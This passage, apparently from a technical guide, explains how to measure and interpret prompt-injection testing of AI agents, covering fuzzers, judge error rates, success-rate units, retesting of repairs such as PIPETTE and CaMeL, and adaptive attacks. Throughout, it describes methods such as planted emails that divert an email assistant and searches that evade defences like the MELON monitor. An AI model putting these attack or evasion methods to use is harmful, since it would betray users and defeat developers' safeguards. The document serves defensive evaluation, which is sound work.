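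The opposite problem is harm that occurs within a familiar sequence of tool calls. If a user asks the assistant to forward an invoice, it opens an email, looks up a contact and sends a message. An injection that changes only the recipient produces the same three calls. The success check will catch the attack if it fully succeeds, but a near miss, such as a message sent to a mistyped version of the attacker's address, will look like normal behaviour.

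The wrapper in VeriGrey records arguments as well as tool names, which could help with this. But if a fuzzer treats every difference in the arguments as new behaviour, each rewording of a draft will count as a discovery and the pool will fill with useless seeds. Zhang and colleagues didn't test how much detail about the arguments works best. For an email assistant, a reasonable compromise is to record whether the recipient is inside or outside the organisation and whether the message has an attachment, and to ignore the wording. For a coding agent, the fuzzer could record whether a command reads or changes files outside the working folder.

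Even with well-chosen details, the number of different tool-call sequences is a poor measure of how thorough a test was. A tester can calculate what share of a program's branches the inputs reached because the number of branches is fixed, but an agent can keep calling tools in new orders for as long as the harness lets it run, and nobody knows how many of those orders are dangerous. A fuzzer may stop finding new sequences because it has run out of useful mutations, even though dangerous behaviour remains undiscovered.

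## Judging and counting successful attacks

A fuzzer produces a list of runs that its success check marked as successful attacks. The list may include false alarms and omit real successes. Even if the list is correct, the attack success rate will be misleading if the tester divides the number of successes by the wrong total.

### Ways to check

The most direct way to judge an attack is to check what has changed. If the resignation letter is in the sent-mail folder, the assistant sent it, whatever it told the user. AgentDojo's programs work this way. *AgentArmor* (2025), which describes a defence against injection, argues that such checks are too rigid because they miss half-finished attacks and actions with a wrong detail. If an assistant sends the letter to a mistyped address, the attack has failed, but a tester would still want to know about it.

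A check on tool calls and their arguments can catch this. The benchmark in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) uses AND and OR to combine checks on the agent's calls and the emails it sent. For the resignation attack, the combined check might require a call to the sending tool, the chief executive's address and a letter in the body. The benchmark scores the attack separately from the user's task, because an agent can complete both. A check that crashes counts as false, so a bug in an attack check would make the agent look safer.

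Text matching takes fewer resources. Early jailbreak studies counted an answer as a success if it didn't begin with a known refusal phrase, according to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026). But an answer can avoid those phrases and still contain nothing useful. With agents, text matching works best for a unique string, such as a fake key that should never appear in an outgoing message.

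Some questions require interpreting text, such as whether a vaguely worded email amounts to a resignation, and testers often give these to another language model, called a judge. *ASPI* (2026) checks the state of the environment first and uses a judge only where rules can't settle the question. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, the judge receives only one extracted field, such as the body of an email, and answers a yes-or-no question about it, so hostile text elsewhere in the trajectory can't influence the verdict. The benchmark asks three times and takes the majority answer, although three calls to the same model will tend to repeat the same mistake.

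### How often judges are wrong

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested the safeguards of leading models for the research organisation FAR.AI. It compared an automated judge with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. It counts an attempt as successful only if the answer passes separate ratings for compliance, relevance and harmful content. This strict rule probably explains both the few false alarms and the many misses.

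Mu ran six judges on the same human-labelled answers, using the same underlying model for the five that needed one. The best, JADES, breaks a harmful question into smaller ones and scores the answer to each. It wrongly counted 5.8% of failed jailbreaks as successful in one dataset and 3.9% in the other. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed with people on 85.5% of the answers in the second dataset. Because only 73 of those 330 answers were successful jailbreaks, a judge can reach that level of agreement and still be wrong about many of the answers it flags as successful. Mu's figures imply that this judge flagged about 85 answers, 30 of them wrongly.

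Results for agents vary more. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, the judge matched the human verdict on 202 of the 210 runs where two people agreed (96%). People found the runs in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) harder to judge, and pairs of annotators agreed on only 128 of 160. The judge matched the human verdict on 109 of those 128 (85%). Annotators had to decide whether the agent had respected its authority and safety boundaries, while LPS-Bench gave a specific criterion for each case. The two benchmarks also used different agents and judges, but a precise definition of harm probably helps both people and models.

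In *PISmith* (2026), the judge disagreed with two human annotators on four of 200 answers, each time accepting a partial or ambiguous result as a success. The paper treats this as a false-alarm rate of at most 2%, but the rate among failed attacks must be higher, because the 200 answers included successful attacks. *MetaBreak* (2025) describes the opposite error. The model under test gave harmful content and then abruptly refused to continue, and the judge scored the attack as a failure, apparently because it gave too much weight to the ending. An email assistant could mislead a judge in the same way by sending the letter and then warning the user about a suspicious email.

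Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for how such errors affect an attack success rate:

measured rate = (share of real hits detected × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

With the error rates of FAR.AI's judge, a true success rate of 50% would be measured as 39%. A true rate of 1% would be measured as 3%, and three out of four reported successes would be false. A judge that is adequate for testing a weak agent can therefore be nearly useless for testing a resilient one. When few runs are flagged, the tester can read them all by hand, but finding missed successes also requires reading a sample of the unflagged runs.

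A comparison of two agents can be unfair even if the same judge scores both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on both systems and the judge is 80% accurate on each. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successful attacks on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second.

### Attempted, completed and repeatable

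An agent can attempt an injected task without completing it, for example by writing a resignation letter that it can't send. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports separate rates for attempted and completed attacks on agents that use a computer or browser. *LivePI* (2026) uses a judge to decide separately whether the agent took steps toward the attacker's goal and whether it achieved it. It also instructs the judge not to count an attack merely because the injected text appears in the record.

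The attempted rate is how often the model obeyed the attacker, and the completed rate is how often harm followed. If a filter blocks every letter, the completed rate is zero, but the assistant depends entirely on that filter to prevent harm. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only actions that the agent executed, so a tester who followed its method would miss this dependence.

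That benchmark also leaves out runs that its checks can't resolve, unless the checks have already found a violation. Suppose 100 runs include 10 hits, 60 clear failures and 30 unresolved runs. Leaving out the unresolved runs gives a success rate of 14%. ASPI counts ambiguous cases as failures, which would give 10%. The true rate could be anything from 10% to 40%, so a report should state the number of unresolved runs.

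A confirmed success still shows only that the attack worked once. Fuzzers try many variants a few times each, so the best score is usually due partly to luck. To account for this, Timm and colleagues tested in stages, first running 1,500 jailbreak variants on eight harmful requests in each subject area. Variants that succeeded on at least four of the eight went on to 24 new requests, and those that succeeded on at least half of these went on to the full set of 72. A variant counted as a "universal" jailbreak only if it worked on at least 75% of the full set.

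The second stage screens out most variants that pass the first by luck. If 1,000 variants each had a 20% chance of succeeding on any request, about 56 would pass the first stage, but each of those would have only about a 0.1% chance of passing the second.

For the email assistant, a tester can restore the environment and run each successful email again, say 20 times. The tester should also run the same user task without the planted email. If the assistant sometimes performs the unwanted action anyway, the email may not have caused it.

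### Success per attempt and success per task

Suppose a planted email has a 5% chance of diverting the assistant, and attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A tester could truthfully report 5% per attempt or 64% per injection task with 20 attempts allowed. If the tester leaves out the unit, a reader could mistake these for results from two very different assistants.

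Chouldechova and colleagues found this confusion in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods that reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the 89% rate made 392 attempts at each harmful request, while the other made one. If each attempt had just a 1% chance of success, at least one of the 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

Researchers sent each of 160 unchanged requests 50 times to an old Llama 2 model, with the randomness of its answers set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer succeeded. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, though with a different judge. A fuzzer should therefore have to succeed more often than its unchanged seed prompts do in the same number of runs.

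A tester can't use the average success rate per attempt alone to calculate how many tasks will succeed at least once over repeated attempts. If 100 injection tasks each have a 5% chance per attempt, about 64 will succeed at least once in 20 attempts each. If five tasks always succeed and 95 never do, the average is also 5%, but only five will succeed in 20 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they raised the randomness of a model's answers. The average success rate of a single answer barely changed except at the highest settings, but the share of requests with at least one success rose because more requests now had a small chance of success.

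### An 85% success rate

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that runs security tests for the company Dreadnode. In about three hours, the agent carried out 674 attacks with 68 harmful goals on Llama Scout, a Meta model from April 2025. The headline attack success rate was 85%.

The 674 attacks contained 7,727 trials, so each attack was a short search of 11 or 12 trials on average. The paper's own breakdown supports several success rates:

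| What counts as a success | Attacks | Share of 674 |
|---|---|---|
| Full jailbreaks | 401 | 59.5% |
| Full and partial jailbreaks | 421 | 62.5% |
| Everything listed as a "finding" | 573 | 85.0% |

The headline figure of 85% matches the number of findings, but it seems to include 152 refusals. That many findings were neither full nor partial jailbreaks, and refusal is the only other outcome in the breakdown. Exactly 152 findings also have the lowest severity rating.

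Success rates for the three kinds of attack were 96%, 100% and 100%, which can't average 85% over the same attacks. These three rates must measure something else, perhaps the share of goals achieved at least once. The paper doesn't report that share for all 68 goals, or the number of successful trials. If each full jailbreak had only one successful trial, the success rate per trial would be about 5% (401 of 7,727).

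Repeated trials also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of failed trials as successes, and its errors are independent, an attack with 11 or 12 failed trials has about a 21% chance of at least one false success. The paper gives no error rate for its judge, the same model that wrote the attacks. The paper calls this model Kimi K2, while Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* calls it Kimi 2.5.

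Help Net Security also points out that a result for a mid-size model from 2025 is weak evidence about current leading systems. It is even weaker evidence about agents, because the test sent prompts to a model without tools and judged its answers.

### What no hits can mean

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts on the email assistant and all of them fail. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible, the tester can look for the rate at which 300 failures in a row would have a 5% chance:

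(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

If every attempt in a test fails, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. After 300 failures, the bound is 1%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 further attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so 300 failures don't rule out that a patient attacker would probably divert the assistant.

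The upper bound on the success rate is higher if the success check misses some successful attacks. If it misses 23.6% of them, as FAR.AI's judge did, the bound rises to 1.3%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 further attempts rises to 73%.

The bound also applies only to attacks chosen in the same way as those tested. Timm and colleagues first combined known jailbreak techniques at random, then had an expert choose the combinations. For Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations were universal jailbreaks (6.3%), compared with 385 of the expert's 500 (77%). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 1.8% to 46%. Even a precise estimate from the random attacks would have greatly understated the expert's success rate.

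Neither approach found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues report this result as a lower bound on the cost of finding one with their method, and say it doesn't guarantee security. They left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

A fuzzer chooses each variant based on earlier results, so its attempts aren't independent. 300 failed emails may be versions of the same bad idea and provide much less evidence than 300 separate ones. The chance of success can also jump when the fuzzer finds a useful seed, and the first 300 failures are then little help in predicting the result of attempt 301.

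An automated attacker's success rate can rise over repeated attempts even if it learns nothing from them. In one set of tests in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an attacker succeeded about 37% of the time at first, over 85% within three rounds and nearly 100% after ten. If each attempt had an independent 37% chance of success, the rate would reach 75% after three attempts and 99% after ten, so repetition alone could explain much of the rise.

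A tester can get a usable upper bound by stopping the search, freezing the collection of attacks, and running a random sample of them on new user tasks. The bound applies to that collection, not to attacks that another search might find.

### Comparing searches on a single run

*Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a search can vary from run to run. The team adapted Go-Explore, a method earlier applied to games, which keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to one and explores from there. Their search varied the user's messages to an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, and had 12 tools for files, email, web access and commands. Some of the files contained planted instructions.

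The search needs a rule for deciding whether a situation is new. Bhatt and colleagues compared a simple rule, which looks only at the names of the tools called, with a detailed one that also includes arguments, outputs and user messages. They ran each for 90 seconds with five random seeds. A random seed is a number that starts the program's random choices, unrelated to the seed inputs of a fuzzer. The table shows the number of alerts from the security detector:

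| Random seed | Tool names only | Detailed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Average without seed 42 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

A tester who used only seed 42 would conclude that the detailed rule was eight times better, while one who used only seed 1337 would conclude that the simple rule was better. The two rules have identical averages when seed 42 is excluded.

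Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the averages settle after three or four seeds, but this depends on the order in which they added the seeds. If seed 42 had come last, the average for the detailed rule would have been 1.75 after four seeds and 4.6 after five. Results can also differ between runs with the same seed. In another experiment, three 60-second runs with seed 42 gave 7, 0 and 0 alerts, probably because the model's own answers vary.

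The researchers counted an attack as verified only if a tool returned text containing an injection, a dangerous action followed immediately and the action succeeded. By this standard, 70–90% of alerts across the experiments were false. The detailed rule produced 16 alerts with seed 42, none of which were verified attacks. Another version of the search, which gave extra points for apparent attacks, learned to trigger the detector and produced 18 alerts, but again no verified attacks.

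Even in the verified attacks, the injected text may not have caused the action, because the standard establishes only that the action came after the text. Some of the search's own messages asked the agent to delete files or show credentials, so the agent may sometimes have been obeying the user.

The paper recommends the simple rule because a run using it found six verified attacks, while a run using the detailed rule found none. But the first run lasted 150 seconds with a filter on, and the second lasted only 90 seconds without it. The researchers themselves warn about this weakness.

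In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees and colleagues (2018) criticised comparisons of software fuzzers that relied on too few runs. They recommended repeating trials and applying statistical tests, giving each fuzzer the same, sufficiently long time to run, stating the starting inputs clearly, and counting real bugs instead of proxies such as crashes that merely look different.

This advice applies to agents but is harder to follow. An agent's failures are harder to detect and reproduce than crashes, and a provider can change the model during the test. Repeating long searches also costs far more when every step calls a model. A tester who can afford only a few searches should publish the result of each one and avoid ranking the fuzzers unless the difference is large and consistent.

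### Estimating what the search has missed

Böhme, who later helped to develop VeriGrey, proposed a way to estimate what a software fuzzer has yet to find. His *STADS* (2018) treats program behaviours like species in an ecological survey. If a survey keeps finding species that it has seen only once, it has probably missed many others. A standard estimate, called Good-Turing, is

chance that the next input shows something new ≈ behaviours seen exactly once ÷ inputs tried

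Suppose the email assistant takes several kinds of harmful action over 300 runs, and four of those kinds occur only once. The estimated chance that the next run produces a new kind is 4/300, or about 1.3%. If no run produces a harmful action, the estimate is zero, so the upper bound above is more informative.

The estimate assumes that every input comes from the same distribution, but a fuzzer violates this assumption whenever it learns from a result. Böhme and colleagues addressed this for grey-box software fuzzers in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021). Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent's behaviour can also vary considerably from run to run, so an input that revealed nothing in one run may still be dangerous.

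The count of behaviours also depends on how the tester groups them. If the tester treats a resignation letter and a false sick note as separate kinds of action, each may have occurred once. If the tester counts both as "unauthorised email", that kind has occurred twice and adds nothing to the estimate. False alarms that occur only once make the search look less complete than it is, while missed hits can make it look more complete.

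Even a good estimate would describe only what this fuzzer is likely to find if it continues in the same way. It would not cover an attacker with a new technique, who is sampling from a different distribution.

### What a report should state

Along with the agent's full configuration, a report should give at least:

- **The harmful action and the success check**, with separate counts of attempted and completed actions.
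- **The check's errors**, measured against human labels on runs of this agent, including runs the check did not flag.
- **The unit of the success rate**, the number of attempts per unit and the treatment of unresolved runs.
- **The choice of attacks**, including whether the search adapted to results, what it could observe, its budget and when it stopped.
- **The result of every independent search**, including those that found nothing.
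- **The repeat rate of each reported attack**, from a restored environment, with control runs that leave out the injection.
- **The agent's success at the user's tasks**, with and without attacks.
- **An upper bound if there were no hits**, with the collection of attacks to which it applies. For example: "None of 300 attacks, drawn at random from a fixed collection, made the assistant send an unauthorised email. The 95% upper bound is 1% per attempt for attacks from this collection, assuming independent attempts and no missed hits."

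## Repairing the agent and interpreting a clean retest

Once a planted email has made the assistant send a resignation letter, the developer can repair the agent in three main ways: retrain the model on the attacks that worked, filter what the agent reads, or restrict what it may do. The tester then attacks the agent again. If every attack fails, either the repair has worked or the new test was too easy, and the tester can't tell which from the number of failed attacks.

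### Three kinds of repair

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, compared examples of all three repairs on AgentDojo, using the small open model Qwen3-4B. They ran five fixed attacks, which are written in advance and don't change in response to the agent, on 420 pairs of user and injection tasks. The table shows the averages:

| Repair | Attack success | User's task finished under attack | User's task finished without an attack |
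|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Retraining (PIPETTE, the researchers' own method) | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |
| Filtering (PromptGuard) | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| Filtering (PIGuard) | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| Restricting (CaMeL) | 1.7% | 37.0% | 57.7% |

PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers that check each tool result for injections. When either flags an email, the agent loses the whole email, including the part the user needs. This explains why an agent with PromptGuard finished fewer tasks under attack than an agent with no protection.

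Without an attack, the filters did not reduce Qwen3-4B's performance. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 74% of AgentDojo's user tasks without a filter and 39% with PIGuard. The two studies used different models and perhaps different settings, so a developer should measure how often a filter discards harmless messages to their own agent.

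CaMeL divides the work between two models. One writes a plan from the user's request alone, before the agent reads any outside data. The other reads that data but can't call tools. A planted email therefore can't add a step to the plan. The design is less suited to tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads, such as "do what the client asks for in her last email".

The developer could also use a much simpler restriction, such as letting the assistant save drafts but not send them, or requiring the user's approval for any message to a new recipient. Such a rule is easier to retest than the other repairs because the tester can check it with forged tool calls alone. If the agent's software always refuses to send, no wording of an email will get the letter sent through that tool. But the rule doesn't restrict other actions, so the assistant could still put a false warning in a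 summary.

Retraining requires access to the model's weights. A developer who rents a closed model usually has to add filters, restrict the agent, or wait for the vendor to improve the model.

### Replaying the attacks that worked

The obvious retest is to run the saved attacks again. This takes little effort and catches regressions, which are old faults that return after a change. A developer should repeat it whenever the model, system prompt or tools change.

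Replaying each attack once is not enough, because an attack may fail by chance. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a public competition whose organisers reran successful attacks on the models those attacks had originally broken. For the Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked again in at least half of the reruns, but far from always. Without any repair, an attack that works half the time has a 50% chance of failing a single replay, but only about a 3% chance of failing five in a row.

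Replaying the same attacks, even repeatedly, doesn't test whether the agent resists new ones. A model retrained on 60 hostile emails will probably resist those 60, even if it has learned nothing that helps against others. The same is true of a filter whose developer adjusted it until it caught all 60.

A repair can also look effective when the attack is so weak that it would have failed without the repair. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to open a recipe page, and text on the page requests a money transfer. The benchmark's own injection failed against both the original model and the retrained one. The researchers then used RL-Hammer, a tool that trains a language model to write injections. After 20 rounds of training, its injection worked on the original model but still failed on the retrained one. Only this stronger attack showed a difference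 between the models, though this is a single case.

A retest is better if the tester keeps some attacks out of the repair. If the fuzzer's seeds cover eight techniques, the tester could give the developer the successful attacks from six of them and save the other two for the retest. Splitting the attacks at random would be less informative, because reworded versions of the same attack would end up in both groups.

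### A larger collection and a weaker repair

He and colleagues tested whether collecting more successful attacks leads to a better repair. They used RL-Hammer and a similar tool, *PISmith*, which both use reinforcement learning to train a model that writes injections. If the agent carries out the injected task, the attacking model receives a reward, and training adjusts its weights to make similar injections more likely. The fuzzers described earlier leave the rewriting model unchanged and improve the pool of seeds instead.

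Each tool attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 pairs of tasks from AgentDyn, a test bed that extends AgentDojo. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained Qwen3-4B separately on each collection and attacked both versions in three new ways on 40 AgentDojo pairs. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and with a second training method, in which the model copies recorded examples of correct behaviour.

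The table shows how many of the 40 tasks ended in a hijacking under the most successful of the three attacks:

| Model | Training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B | Copying | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Copying | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons, but only the first gap is large. The others are gaps of only one or two tasks and could easily be due to chance.

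The large gap is uncertain too. It amounts to 20 percentage points (47.5% against 27.5%), and if the two results are treated as independent, an approximate 95% interval is

0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.475 × 0.525 ÷ 40 + 0.275 × 0.725 ÷ 40)

This gives an interval from about −1 to 41 points, so the result is just compatible with no difference. The interval also doesn't account for randomness in training, which might produce a different model if repeated.

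Results for each task would allow a sharper, paired test because both versions faced the same 40 tasks. A paired test looks only at the tasks where the two versions differ. If the 19 tasks include all 11 of the others, eight tasks count against the larger collection and none against the smaller one. A split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if the two versions were equally resilient. If the 19 and the 11 have no tasks in common, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 11 would occur about 20% of the time. The paper identifies the 40 tasks but doesn't give each outcome. The two totals may also come from different attacks, since each is the highest of three.

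The researchers deliberately chose 40 difficult tasks, on which fixed attacks had already hijacked the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so 47.5% isn't an estimate of how often the retrained model would fail in general.

The experiment is still good evidence against measuring a repair by the number of attacks. Zorz (2026) concludes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that when a vendor reports testing an agent against thousands of successful attacks, buyers can reasonably ask how many were the same attack.

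Some of the repairs with lower numbers in the table also made the agent much worse at its ordinary tasks. After Llama-3.1-8B learned by copying from RL-Hammer's collection, it finished only 15 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks when no attack was present, compared with 39 before. A tester who counted only hijackings would have rated this one of the better repairs.

### Rewarding new techniques

He and colleagues attribute the weaker repair partly to mode collapse, in which an attacking model finds one technique that works and keeps using it. RL-Hammer and PISmith both include measures against repetition, but these apply to wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their attacking model could satisfy such a measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. PISmith encourages varied wording most strongly while attacks are failing, and much less once they succeed.

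PIPETTE rewards new techniques instead. After each successful attack, a language model explains how the injection diverted the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. PIPETTE converts the explanations into lists of numbers and finds 32 recurring components, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished. When a later attack succeeds, another model rates from 1 to 5 how fully the known components explain it. PIPETTE converts this rating to a scale from 0 to 1, called the explainability score, and calculates an extra reward:

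extra reward = success × (1 − explainability score)

Success is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it didn't. In a hypothetical example, a successful attack with a score of 0.25 earns an extra 0.75, while a reworded version of a familiar attack earns almost nothing. A failed attack earns nothing, however original it is, so the attacking model can't collect the reward by writing nonsense. PIPETTE updates the components every 25 training steps and keeps the old records, which stops the model from collecting the reward again by returning to an abandoned technique.

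The same score can be used to estimate how varied a collection is. He et al. checked how well the techniques in each collection explained attacks from a separate published method. For Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off at about 0.20 for RL-Hammer's collection and stopped rising after the first 50 training steps for PISmith's. The score for PIPETTE's collection reached about 0.60.

Retraining Qwen3-4B on the attacks PIPETTE collected, with the same reinforcement learning as before, reduced the worst result to 8 hijacked tasks out of 40. This fits the explanation that variety matters, but PIPETTE also collected 8,299 attacks, more than either of the other tools. Nobody has checked PIPETTE's ratings against human judgement, and the researchers say they haven't shown that low variety alone caused the earlier gap.

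Even without PIPETTE, a tester who reports a clean retest can count the techniques tried as well as the attacks.

### Teaching the agent to finish its task

A second part of PIPETTE tries to keep retraining from making the agent too cautious. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent gets a reward only if it finishes the user's task and ignores the injection. An agent that ignores the injection but gives up on the task gets the same reward as one that obeys the attacker, and the reward doesn't indicate where either went wrong.

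PIPETTE therefore trains the agent to make two checks before each action: whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. It also scores each token that the agent produces after reading an injection:

token score = ln(probability if told to ignore the injection ÷ probability if told to follow it)

In an invented example, the model would choose a token 60% of the time if told to ignore the planted email and 20% of the time if told to obey it. The token's score is ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1, so training makes it more likely. Tokens that suit the attacker's task get negative scores. The developer can calculate these scores during training because they know which text is the injection, information the finished agent doesn't have.

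When He and colleagues added these parts one at a time, they found that reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's collection provided most of the protection against attacks. It lowered the success rate of one fixed attack from 46.2% to 3.6%, and the two additions lowered it further to 1.4%. The token scores helped more with ordinary tasks. The retrained agent finished 59 of 97 tasks without them, one fewer than the original model, and 63 with them. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they don't suggest that PIPETTE made the agent overly cautious.

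### PIPETTE against adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack changes in response to the agent. He and colleagues used two automated searches that rewrite an injection after each failure. The table gives the results for the more successful one, a genetic search that made up to 248 attempts on each of the 40 difficult tasks:

| Model | Hijacked tasks, original model | Hijacked tasks, earlier retraining method | Hijacked tasks, PIPETTE |
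|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 5 (Meta-SecAlign) | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 | 12 (SecOPD) | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37 | Not tested | 4 |

PIPETTE did much better than the original models and the earlier methods. However, with only 40 tasks, the 4 hijackings are compatible with a true hijacking rate of about 3% to 24%. PIPETTE also lowered the share of users' tasks that the largest model, Qwen3.6-27B, finished under this search, from 97.5% to 90%.

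The fixed attacks made the methods look more alike. On AgentDojo with Qwen3.6-27B, these attacks averaged a 0.5% success rate against both SecOPD and PIPETTE. A tester who used only the fixed attacks would have missed the difference between 12 hijacked tasks and 2.

The attacker in these adaptive tests was fairly weak. A small model with four billion parameters wrote the injections, using standard instructions that didn't mention PIPETTE. A real attacker could use a stronger model and learn about PIPETTE from the paper. The researchers also ran only one round of attack and repair, so they didn't search for weaknesses that the retraining might have created.

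### Defences that passed fixed tests

The genetic search came from *The Attacker Moves Second*, where Nasr and colleagues had given it a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and up to 800 attempts per test case. They tested 12 published defences using this search, reinforcement learning, human attackers and an optimiser with access to a model's weights. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

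For the defences tested on AgentDojo, the researchers compared the search with one of the benchmark's fixed attacks. The percentages are shares of 80 test cases:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
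| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the agent again without the user's request) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A developer who added any of these defences and ran the fixed attack would have seen no successful attacks and could have concluded that the defence worked. The search succeeded in three-quarters of the cases on the unprotected model, and adding PromptGuard did not change that figure.

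Spotlighting and PIGuard reduced the search's success on GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger search budget would overcome these defences, but they didn't test this. A defence that only makes attacks take more effort can still be useful, as long as the developer doesn't mistake it for one that stops them.

Knowing how a defence works helps the attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and flags a possible injection if the agent makes the same tool calls. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and in 95% when the attacker knew its design. The successful attacks behaved differently in the two runs. PIPETTE has not yet been tested against an attacker who knows its design.

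Results for Meta-SecAlign, one of the retraining methods in He and colleagues' comparison, show how much measured resilience can depend on the attacker. He and colleagues' genetic search hijacked the 8-billion-parameter version in 12.5% of their tasks. *Learning to Inject* (2026), which describes another tool based on reinforcement learning, reports that attacks on the 70-billion-parameter version succeeded 21.88% of the time, while template attacks failed completely. Nasr and colleagues' search reached a 96% success rate against the larger version. The tasks and models differ, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the attacker's strength, but a developer who had only the lowest figure would have been far too confident in the repair.

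Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their tests because the attacks would certainly fail in most of the chosen cases, where the agent settles on its plan before it reads the injection. To test such designs, they recommend choosing tasks where the plan depends partly on outside data. A clean result on other tasks is little evidence that the agent will resist attacks when outside data can influence its plan.

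### People and automated searches

Nasr and colleagues also compared their search with human attackers. More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, and the search attacked 29 of the same scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favours the people, because many tried each scenario independently and the search had only one run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search might therefore match a skilled individual, but one run can't replace a large group of people with different ideas.

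*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a much larger competition that shows what such a group can do. Gray Swan ran it in March and April 2025 with the UK government's AI Security Institute. Nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on agents running on 22 models, and more than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed on every kind of harmful behaviour it faced.

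The organisers then turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark. With one attempt, these attacks produced 20–60% of the harmful behaviours, depending on the model. Within 10 to 100 attempts, they produced nearly all of the behaviours on most models. People had found the attacks, but a program could then repeat them on new models with little effort. The competition didn't include an automated search, so only the smaller study directly compares people with automated search.

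Human testing may be getting harder to organise. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive says that models have become much more robust and that fewer people are able and willing to attack them. His company sells this kind of testing, so he has an interest in presenting it as difficult. In October 2026, Gray Swan opened a contest on indirect prompt injection with $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI.

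### Reading a model's published figure

A single model's published attack success rate can look reassuringly low. In the competition whose organisers reran successful attacks, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of 13 models, at 0.5% per attempt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. Developers of several of the models helped organise the competition, as did government institutes in the UK and the US.

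The 0.5% represents roughly 60 successes in about 12,000 attempts. Participants who kept trying got Claude Opus 4.5 to carry out 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours in the final results at least once. For every model, successes continued to rise roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

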